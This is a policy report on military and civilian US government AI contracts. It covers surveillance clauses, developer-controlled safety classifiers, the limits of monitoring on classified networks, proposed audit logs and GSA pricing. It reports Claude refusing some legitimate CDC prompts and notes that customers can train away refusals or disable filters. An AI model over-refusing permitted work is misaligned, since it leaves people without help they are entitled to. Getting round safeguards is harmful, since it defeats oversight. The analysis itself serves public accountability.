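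OpenAI's original surveillance clause required the Pentagon to follow existing law when it handled private information, and barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. But much of what AI could do with personal data is already legal. Agencies can buy location and browsing records from data brokers, and a model can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life (Fortune, 2026). When a user of X asked about bulk analysis of commercial data, OpenAI's national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, has bought Americans' location data without a warrant and with its lawyers' approval, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

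On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that names "commercially acquired" data and prohibits its use for "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the language but not yet signed it. On a plain reading, the amendment prohibits something that existing law allows. The Pentagon had therefore agreed to at least part of what Anthropic wanted, days after excluding the company.

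The Pentagon may not accept the plain reading of the amendment. The amendment opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it does not restrict lawful surveillance. It also covers only intentional surveillance. Agencies that spy on foreigners routinely pick up information about Americans, which they call incidental collection. Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the word "intentionally" could negate the prohibition unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would call it "surveillance" if a model compiled dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his point can be checked against the published clause, which does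 not define "surveillance".

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI has not published a clause to that effect, and Carson did not believe the contract contained one.

According to OpenAI, the contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so a later change in the law would not widen what the Pentagon may do. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for the Pentagon's weapons directive but cites the surveillance statutes by their usual titles, which stay the same when Congress amends them. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle the question.

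### Control of the safeguards

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, which includes classifiers that it can update while the Pentagon uses the model. Contract papers that the government released after a lawsuit confirm what OpenAI has said about the role of its staff. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The government blacked out an entire section called "System Oversight". The papers released on Google and xAI have no such section, but this means little because the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks.

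Google's reported terms give the government more say than OpenAI's. According to Bullock, in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked something lawful the Pentagon wanted to do. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract was less permissive, but warned that unpublished clauses might undercut OpenAI's assurances. Google described its agreement as access to commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms".

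The Pentagon wanted looser safeguards from OpenAI too. A version of its contract that the government released calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", and a separate document shows that both sides agreed to a version with the same number on 6 February. OpenAI says that the released text was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon removed it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the text was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI's account is right, a supplier could refuse such a demand and still win a larger agreement three weeks later.

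By February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. OpenAI later wrote that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards", but its announcement did not list them. The two accounts are consistent only if the safeguards OpenAI had already lifted were not among them.

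### xAI and the agreements of 1 May

xAI seems to have put up the least resistance. Before the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, an official said that one developer had accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification, and a source told Axios that it was xAI. The company has not published any limits that it negotiated.

The Pentagon's 1 May list consists of SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is included because of xAI's models, according to *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026). The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers secret and more highly classified networks and permits "lawful operational use". *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that some companies were still settling details and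 that the Pentagon gave no prices or starting dates.

Not all eight suppliers were developers making new concessions. OpenAI, Google and xAI already had agreements, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide computing infrastructure. The Miami Herald judged the agreements with cloud companies less important than those with developers, whose terms determine how the Pentagon can use the models.

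Nvidia's agreement could matter more. According to TechSpot, it centres on the company's Nemotron models, which are open, so a customer can inspect and modify them. If the Pentagon runs its own altered copy, Nvidia has no safety stack to restrict its use and cannot withdraw the model, so OpenAI's kind of technical control is impossible, whatever the contract permits.

Around this time, Hegseth told Congress that the Pentagon follows the law and that humans make lethal decisions (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026). His statement describes current practice, which a later secretary could change.

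### Contracts as a substitute for law

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls the American approach "regulation by contract". Congress has not written specific rules for military AI, so officials and companies settle questions about surveillance and targeting in private. Their agreements bind only the parties, who can rewrite them without public debate. She cites OpenAI's amendment, which followed a public backlash and had no formal legal review. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced it on social media.

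Tillipman thinks the main weakness is that the government interprets "lawful". OpenAI's limits refer to laws and policies that the Pentagon applies every day. The company and the Pentagon may agree today on what the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches requires. But if government lawyers later adopt a more permissive reading, officials can act on it at once, and OpenAI can object only afterwards. Anthropic had wanted explicit bans that did not depend on the government's view of the law.

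An objection would then take months or years to resolve. OpenAI's options in the meantime depend on whether it signed a standard contract or an Other Transaction agreement. It did not say which, though the released papers suggest that it amended its prototype award of July 2025. It could terminate for a breach, but by then the misuse would have happened. The government might also refuse to let a supplier leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that officials would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before the military had a replacement.

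The published clauses also do not settle what happens if OpenAI's safety stack blocks a lawful request. Hegseth's January memo told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical blocks as well as contract terms. Altman told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government as a customer "even if our safety stack annoys them". On that account, the safeguards last only as long as the Pentagon values the models enough to put up with the restrictions.

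OpenAI answers that technical controls protect people better than written prohibitions. A contract cannot stop an officer from typing a forbidden request, but a classifier might block it. OpenAI said that other developers had weakened their safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. This was a fair criticism of Anthropic's arrangement, under which the company could not monitor or block what the Pentagon did with Claude. Tillipman herself accepts that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection available, because it can act before harm is done.

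Whether a request is legal often depends on facts the request doesn't contain. An analyst who asks a model to match names to addresses types the same words whether the people are foreign suspects or American protesters. To distinguish these cases, a classifier would need information about the source of the data and the intended use of the result. Technical controls are probably more useful against requests that are forbidden in every context, and a law or contract still has to define those requests.

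Technical control also creates the danger the Pentagon said it saw in Anthropic. A developer that can update classifiers on a running system could interrupt an operation, deliberately or by mistake. Tillipman writes that the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of a shutdown during an operation, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that it runs the safeguards itself. If OpenAI described its powers accurately, the Pentagon gave it more practical control than Anthropic had, and did so on the day it moved to exclude Anthropic for having too much. Perhaps officials trusted OpenAI not to use that control against a lawful order, but then the safety stack offers little protection against dangerous uses that are legal, which were the ones Anthropic worried about.

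Contracts can still give the state information that no statute requires. Under the July 2025 awards, all four developers agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, take part in crisis simulations and forecast risks from coming systems. They also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, so they help it decide what it needs and which risks to worry about. The briefings would be more useful if the government could check them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and she wanted independent assessments instead.

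### Whether buying loosened the limits

OpenAI and Google relaxed their general policies on military work before the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use". OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped the pledge it made after Project Maven not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. The Pentagon's demand came that autumn, so it cannot explain these changes. The hope of winning defence contracts might explain them. Google changed its policy five months before its award, but the timing alone doesn't show that this was the reason.

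Anthropic made its concessions later, during contract talks. Less is on record about xAI. Its founder, Elon Musk, had long opposed making "new tools for killing people", yet the company entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. OpenAI joined the contest in a smaller role, turning spoken commands into digital instructions, and said this complied with its usage policy.

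After the January memo, OpenAI and Google changed their contracts more than their stated principles. Both still say they oppose domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, though Google adds "without appropriate human oversight". But they mostly gave up the power to decide what those words mean in practice. Neither company had an earlier contract for classified work, so the best comparison is with the terms Anthropic insisted on. OpenAI's limits are looser than those, and Google's are looser still.

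Competition plausibly led suppliers to accept these terms, since OpenAI did so soon after Anthropic was excluded. Altman told employees that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". A developer that believes this has little reason to refuse, because it would lose the contract without preventing the use. By the time Google signed, its managers could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar language.

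The Pentagon's threats also pushed companies to accept its terms. An official admitted to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was useful for setting the tone of the other negotiations. Nolan notes that Google could argue that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms before any company had been excluded, which favours competition as the explanation, although the threat to Anthropic was already public. The evidence does not show whether OpenAI and Google acted from fear of losing business to a rival or fear of punishment.

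### What staff and customers could change

OpenAI's amendment shows that pressure can also tighten a contract. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and at least one senior OpenAI employee resigned. Some users boycotted ChatGPT, which helped Claude reach the top of Apple's App Store. Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework it. Three days after the original announcement, OpenAI had added the clause on purchased data. Staff and customers acted at the same time, so it is hard to tell which group had more influence.

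More than 600 Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, on 27 April, urging him to refuse classified work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google signed its deal with the Pentagon at 4 p.m. that day, a source told Bloomberg Government for *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter later gathered about a thousand signatures, and management replied in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the military. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

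In 2018 a larger protest had helped persuade Google not to renew its Project Maven contract. A former employee who resigned over that project told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened workers' bargaining position, and that Google had closed many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that staff used to organise. A current researcher said many colleagues did not know about the new agreement. Refusing also carried more risk for management in 2026, because Google had just seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused. In 2018 Google had stood to lose only one contract.

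### Several suppliers instead of one

The Pentagon said it signed so many agreements to avoid depending on one company. Claude had been the only frontier model on its classified networks. Michael said the department had learned that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that it now had both open and proprietary models, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

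The Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, took longer to diversify. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon promised that other models would follow soon. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). For almost nine months, the only frontier models on the platform were Google's, and more than 1.3 million people had used it by May. The Pentagon evidently signed contracts with several suppliers more quickly than it got their products to users.

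Having several suppliers makes lock-in less likely. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, also expects users to learn the models' weaknesses faster by comparing their answers. But having several suppliers makes any one developer's limits less effective. An official whose request ChatGPT refuses may be able to try Grok or a modified open model instead, so the least restrictive supplier largely determines what the Pentagon can do.

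The Pentagon could require the same safeguards of every supplier. OpenAI asked it to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies, which might have made them a minimum standard. Two months later, according to The Information, Google agreed to adjust its safeguards whenever the government asked.

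## Classified networks: who can see what a model is used for

A contract that forbids a use of AI protects people only if somebody can find out when an official ignores it. The developer often can on a commercial service, but it may see nothing on a classified network, and auditors, legislators and judges all have gaps in their access too. The best-documented example is Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, because Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion made a description of the system public.

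### Claude Gov from delivery to use

Anthropic announced Claude Gov on 5 June 2025 and said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" already had it (The Washington Times, 2025). Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company trained the Claude Gov models to work with classified documents, which the commercial version may refuse to handle. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the government's uses of Claude.

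Judge Lin's August 2026 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Anthropic's model is delivered and tested. Anthropic delivers the finished model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor as a fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that will host the model then test its security and behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it answers the Pentagon's questions and requests.

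Once the Pentagon has approved the model, the weights stay fixed, so Claude cannot drift or degrade by itself. Anthropic has no access to the weights and cannot send out a quick fix. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon installs when it chooses. Anthropic can therefore influence how Claude behaves only before delivery.

A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score and records it, but it cannot block anything or change an answer. Anthropic cannot read the prompts or the scores. Emil Michael said on a podcast that Anthropic asked Palantir after the Maduro raid whether the military had used its AI (Fortune, 2026), a question Anthropic would not have needed to ask if it could see its customer's prompts.

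Most of this description comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and the company had an interest in showing that it could not interfere. But the government, which ran the systems he described, did not rebut his account and relied on his description of the testing in its own argument. The description is therefore probably accurate, though incomplete. The monitor offers no protection unless someone reads the risk scores, and Lin's order leaves open who in the Pentagon reads them, how long it keeps them and whether a high score has ever led to an inquiry.

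### The commercial version and the disease-control incident

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to follow human values and intentions, running software that looks for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy.

This version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, in 2025. The order does not describe the prompts, but the model likely refused them because questions about dangerous pathogens look much the same whether they come from an epidemiologist or from somebody planning an attack. Anthropic had still not fully fixed the problem by the following winter, when an email from the contract talks described it as "almost resolved". Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or that it was unhappy with the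 result.

A refusal during an outbreak could lead to deaths, so the government had reason to cite the incident in court. But the incident involved a product with active safeguards that Anthropic had not yet adapted to the customer. It is weak evidence about Claude Gov, whose monitor cannot refuse requests, although the model itself still could.

Keeping the developer out also makes a model's faults harder to fix. Anthropic could help the CDC in this incident because it learned of the refusals. If Claude Gov wrongly refused an analyst's request on a secret network, or gave dangerous help that it should have refused, Anthropic would hear of it only if the Pentagon chose to report it. Without a report, the next version might have the same fault.

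### OpenAI's cloud and Google's air gap

OpenAI stays involved under its cloud-only design because it runs the safety stack itself. The company wrote that this arrangement will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon stays within OpenAI's limits. To do that, someone at the company has to see prompts, risk scores or summaries of them. OpenAI has not published which of these its staff can see, how long it may keep them, or whom staff may tell if they find a violation.

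An air-gapped system has no connection to the public internet or to the developer. The Next Web reported that Google cannot see the queries or outputs on such a network, or the decisions officials make with them. Google's employees had warned in their April letter to Sundar Pichai, quoted by the Washington Examiner, that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The agreement also covers work on Google's own infrastructure, where the company might keep more control. How much classified work runs in each setting is not public.

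Some safeguards remain when the developer has no connection to the model. The model's trained refusals are part of its weights, though a customer with full access to the weights can train them away. The developer can also deliver filters, which are separate programs, but the customer runs them and can switch them off. The developer can no longer notice patterns over time, such as one user asking hundreds of harmless-looking questions whose answers add up to a dossier. It also cannot withdraw a model it has delivered, but it can decline to supply the next one, which gives it some influence because models go out of date quickly.

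| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified cloud | Air-gapped system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Yes | Yes, adapted to secret work | Yes | Yes, unless the customer retrains the model |
| Filter that can block a request | Yes, in some cases | No | Yes, according to OpenAI | Possible, under the customer's control |
| How the developer changes safeguards | Directly | By supplying a new model | Directly, according to OpenAI | Through updates the customer agrees to install |
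| What the developer sees | Activity its safeguards detect | Nothing directly | Enough to verify its limits, according to OpenAI | Nothing |

OpenAI's design may now conflict with government policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it, without the government's knowledge and approval. Claude Gov, as Lin described it, meets this requirement once the Pentagon has installed it. But OpenAI controls a classifier that blocks requests, which prevents some uses. OpenAI could reply that the Pentagon knew about its safety stack and approved it in the contract. That reply works only if the knowledge and approval condition covers blocking as well as modification, and the grammar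 allows both readings. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI and the Pentagon have changed the design since June.

### Exemptions from the rules on AI

For about 20 months the United States had public rules on AI in national security work. President Biden issued a memorandum on the subject on 24 October 2024. His 2023 executive order on AI had required it, as the law firm Covington (2024) explained. An accompanying framework banned some uses. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or remove human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The framework also required agencies to take precautions with other high-impact uses and to list those uses every year.

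Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the new text asks agencies to respect constitutional rights but gives little information about how. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change, because both presidents made human commanders responsible for how their units use AI (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). EPIC's complaint matters more for oversight, because an inspector can check an agency's conduct against a specific ban or a list of uses much more easily than against a general duty to obey the law.

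A replacement policy may fill part of the gap. Trump gave the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for sensitive government networks, 90 days, until 3 September, to write one. He asked for reporting requirements but did not say that the policy or the reports must be public. He also ordered a classified annex by the same date, so the public cannot compare the full set of current rules with those of 2024.

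Civilian agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI uses since a 2020 executive order. The current instructions, in the budget office's 2025 memorandum M-25-21, exempt the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and AI that is part of a national security system in any other department. By law, these systems include networks used for intelligence, military command and weapons. An agency may therefore have to list a chatbot it uses to sort public comments, even though a military unit that uses the same model to help choose targets does not have to list it. Trump asked for the new national security policy to match M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", which leaves officials free to keep the exemption.

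The European Union's AI Act similarly excludes AI systems that governments or private contractors supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3)). If an army also lends a system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies again. A developer that sells a general-purpose model on the European market also keeps its duties for that model, even if an army is one of the customers. But the Act gives regulators no power to inspect what the army does with the model. One reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

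### What each overseer can see

A developer has no general legal right to know how a government uses its model. What it can see depends on the contract and the system's design. Cleared employees, such as the staff OpenAI places with the military, may see much of this use, but the law forbids them to disclose classified information publicly. A 1998 law lets some contractors working for intelligence agencies take an urgent concern to Congress through an inspector general. Doing so would be risky, particularly because basic whistleblower protections do not automatically apply to Other Transaction agreements.

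Outside evaluators, such as universities and specialist testing companies, can examine a publicly available model. They have no right to enter a classified network, and their results for the public model may not apply to a version with different training and filters. Under Biden, the government sent frontier models to a civilian body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for voluntary testing. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that Trump's memorandum brings testing in-house. The testers will have better access, but they will work for the institutions that want to use the model. Nobody can learn from a test before deployment what officers ask the model for afterwards.

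Inspectors general probably combine access and independence best. They audit and investigate a department from within, and the Inspector General Act of 1978 entitles them to its records, including classified ones. In principle, they could read Claude Gov's risk scores and question the people who wrote the prompts. However, the defence secretary may stop an inquiry that needs information about operational plans, intelligence or other sensitive matters if he decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell Congress. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025 along with more than a dozen others.

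The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, is outside the executive branch and so harder for a president to control. It has a legal right to agency records and can sue to get most of them. It cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and intelligence agencies have often resisted its requests. GAO is more likely to find out whether the Pentagon has working controls than to review a particular operation. It found, for example, that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That month, Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, and the Pentagon was insisting that it alone should decide how to use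 AI.

Congressional committees can demand a lot of information. The law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" and the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of sensitive military operations within 48 hours. But these duties concern activities, so a notice about a raid need not mention that a model helped to plan it. Few congressional staff hold the necessary clearances, and fewer have the expertise to ask for a model's logs. Committees also depend on departments to answer properly. Hegseth's six notices about Anthropic's designation were identical and left out the required discussion of milder measures, and a court ruled on the omission only because Anthropic sued.

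Courts can order the government to produce evidence, but only in a case that somebody has the right to bring. A person investigated with a secret model is unlikely to know it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to do so soon. Even a plaintiff with proof may lose if the government persuades the judge that a trial would expose state secrets. A special court supervises some foreign intelligence surveillance, but it does not generally review personal data that agencies buy or most surveillance carried out abroad.

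Anthropic did not have these difficulties. It knew that the government had harmed it, and it could afford the lawyers. The government also filed the whole administrative record publicly, which is largely why outsiders know how Claude Gov works. The case was about the government's treatment of a supplier, so the judges had little reason to ask whom the military had watched or attacked with the model's help. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), tried to draw the D.C. Circuit's attention to how much data the Pentagon collects and what AI could do with it.

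The public sees what developers announce, what journalists uncover and what officials release. The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request records but exempts classified information and trade secrets, and either exemption can cover the relevant documents. For example, the government blacked out the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract papers. The public does not know how many people use frontier models on classified networks, how often those models refuse a request, or what the Pentagon's tests have found. When the Pentagon announced its eight agreements in May, it was unclear which of the companies already had permission to run their products on those networks, according to DefenseScoop.

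### The reasons for secrecy

Much of this secrecy is justified. A prompt can name a target, reveal how an agency obtained a recording or show what worries a commander. An enemy could learn from test results which inputs cause the model to make mistakes. A foreign intelligence service might recruit any company employee with access, and hackers might get in through any connection to the developer's systems. These are good reasons for an air gap even if the military trusts the developer completely.

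Michael argues on democratic grounds that no company should dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026)). That argument does not justify hiding operations from Congress, because legislators must see what officials do to tell whether they are following the law and whether it needs changing. The argument also depends more on public overseers when developers can check less of what their models are used for.

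Officials also keep secrets out of habit or to avoid embarrassment. The Pentagon blames outdated procedures for "dysfunction" in how it classifies and declassifies information. In October 2026 it launched a trial of AI to manage that work (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Better tools might help officials release harmless records sooner. But a model that learned from officials' past decisions might also repeat their caution, and overseers would then need to check the classification model as well.

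### Checks that can work inside a classified system

Overseers can learn much without exposing operations. The most useful step would be to keep logs of prompts, answers and risk scores where the model's users cannot delete them. Claude Gov already produces part of this record. The logs should also identify the user, the source of the data and the legal authority for each request. With that context, an inspector could judge requests that a classifier cannot tell apart by their wording. Trump's memorandum provides some basis for such logs because it requires systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor their operation and outcomes and correct them.

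American surveillance law offers a precedent. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies and may later search them for information about Americans. Staff must record those searches, and cleared officials from the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office audit them. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches, including some for information on protesters and political donors. The bureau tightened its rules and changed its software. Its searches for Americans' information fell from almost three million in the year ending November 2021 to about 57,000 in the year ending November 2023.

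Auditors found those abuses only after they had happened, and correcting them took years. The reforms also followed pressure from a court and from Congress, which had to decide whether to renew the law. No comparable deadline applies to the military's use of frontier models. Still, the case shows that auditors with security clearances can use logs to uncover misuse on secret systems, and that the government can publish totals without revealing operations. The Pentagon could publish the number of flagged prompts, refusals and confirmed violations.

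A central log would be a valuable target for spies, since it would show what thousands of analysts were working on. Analysts who expect an auditor to read every question may also avoid the model or leave out useful detail. Both problems would be reduced if the log stayed on the same classified network and auditors could open the full text only for a sample or after a high score.

Someone has to read the logs, and developers' staff understand the models best. Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that companies can get staff cleared, though not quickly. But developers want to keep the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon has reason not to show a supplier how it fights. Technical specialists working for the inspectors general or GAO would avoid both problems, if those offices could hire and clear them. Vacancies in the Pentagon's own AI office suggest that recruitment would need money and political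 support. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract, Axios reported. That would catch some faults early but would not replace inspection during use.

Classified incident reports would help catch problems that an inspector's sample misses. Military intelligence units already have to report questionable activities through a chain of oversight officials, and the Pentagon could extend that duty to all uses of frontier models. It would need a broader definition of an incident than the one in Trump's memorandum, which covers malfunctions, lost data and attacks on the system, but not an officer using a working model to spy on a political opponent. The memorandum's public text doesn't create a duty to report even a malfunction, because it defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term in its instructions.

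The inspector general and the relevant committees could receive full reports, and the developer could receive a shorter version. Anthropic could then learn that Claude had misread a certain kind of map or refused a certain kind of medical question without learning which operation was under way, and fix the fault in the next version, as it did for the CDC. When an inspector confirms a breach of a developer's usage policy, the developer could receive a similar notice that omits the names and the mission. The government would keep control of its secrets, and the developer would have some evidence for deciding whether to renew the contract.

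## One-dollar deals for US civilian agencies

Most civilian agencies use frontier models for unclassified office work. In 2025, five companies agreed to supply whole agencies for a dollar or less through GSA's OneGov discount programme. Suppliers have long used very low opening prices to win customers who will later find it hard to leave, and ProPublica has compared these deals with Microsoft's earlier free offers to the government. The first deals ran out in autumn 2026, so we can now see what the suppliers asked for next.

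### What the first offers included

OpenAI made the first offer in August 2025, when it cut the price of ChatGPT Enterprise to $1 per agency for a year. The Schedule price had been $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson said in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. Anthropic matched the $1 price six days later and also offered it to Congress and the courts. Later suppliers offered lower prices. The last column of the table comes from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated on 25 November 2026 ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI).

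| Supplier | First price | Length | What it included | Terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | One year | ChatGPT Enterprise and training | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | Up to one year | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | One year | Gemini for Government | $0.47 until February 2027 |
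| xAI | $0.42 per agency | 18 months | Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and help from xAI's engineers | $0.42 until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Until spring 2027 | An AI search tool that runs on several companies' models | $0.25 until March 2027 |

The one-dollar price did not cover everything. OpenAI allowed unlimited use of its advanced models for only the first 60 days. Agencies could then buy packs of credits, and they could also pay for extra support, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*, a page by Carahsoft, the reseller that handled the orders. xAI offered paid subscriptions with higher usage limits and stronger security.

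A GSA spokesperson said that OpenAI's $1 price covered everyone in an agency, but GSA's *OneGov IT* list, as of 1 May 2026, gave the price as $1 per user. An agency of 10,000 people would therefore pay either $1 or $10,000, compared with $1.91 million at the old price.

### From a flat fee to payment by use

On 10 September 2026, three weeks before its first deal ended, OpenAI agreed new terms with GSA. Agencies now pay half of OpenAI's normal price for the tokens they use. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, and agencies are charged both for what users send to the model and for what it writes back. There is no minimum order, and OpenAI waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Anthropic followed on 27 October with a 40 per cent discount and no minimum order.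 Both companies extended their discounts to state and local governments.

Under a flat fee, an agency knows its bill in advance, and the supplier bears the cost if staff use the model more than expected. Payment by use moves that risk to the agency, which must place and fund its own order, according to OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations*. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that such bills are hard to predict because suppliers do not explain clearly how they count and charge for tokens.

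Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff who work 250 days a year, and each uses 50,000 tokens a day. That is plausible for someone who asks questions about a few long documents, because the model processes the text again with each new question. Suppose also that the list price averages $5 per million tokens for both companies, though real prices vary by model and are higher for text the model writes than for text it reads. The agency would use 10,000 × 250 × 50,000 = 125 billion tokens a year, which would cost $625,000 at list price and $312,500 with OpenAI's discount.

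| Tokens per person per day | Tokens per year | List price | OpenAI, 50% off | Anthropic, 40% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25 billion | $125,000 | $62,500 | $75,000 |
| 50,000 | 125 billion | $625,000 | $312,500 | $375,000 |
| 500,000 | 1.25 trillion | $6.25 million | $3.13 million | $3.75 million |
| 50,000 for most staff, 5 million for 500 programmers | 744 billion | $3.72 million | $1.86 million | $2.23 million |

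An agency that paid $1 in the first year would pay about $312,500 in the second for moderate use, much less than the $1.91 million it would have paid under the old subscription. With OpenAI's discount, it would pay more than under the subscription only if average use exceeded about 306,000 tokens per person per day.

A small group of heavy users can push an agency towards that level. The last row of the table assumes that 500 programmers use coding agents, which read and rewrite many files on their own and can easily consume millions of tokens a day. These programmers are 5 per cent of the staff but account for 84 per cent of the bill. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, warned of the same problem in a post that Wilkinson quotes. GSA tells agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly.

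GSA (2026) promised agencies "more than two years of stable, discounted pricing", but the terms it listed fix only the discount, and OpenAI still sets the list price. The agreement also includes "most-favored pricing protections", according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). Such clauses usually entitle a customer to prices at least as good as those of comparable customers. They would stop OpenAI from raising prices for the government alone, but probably not from raising them for everyone.

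### What the savings figures measure

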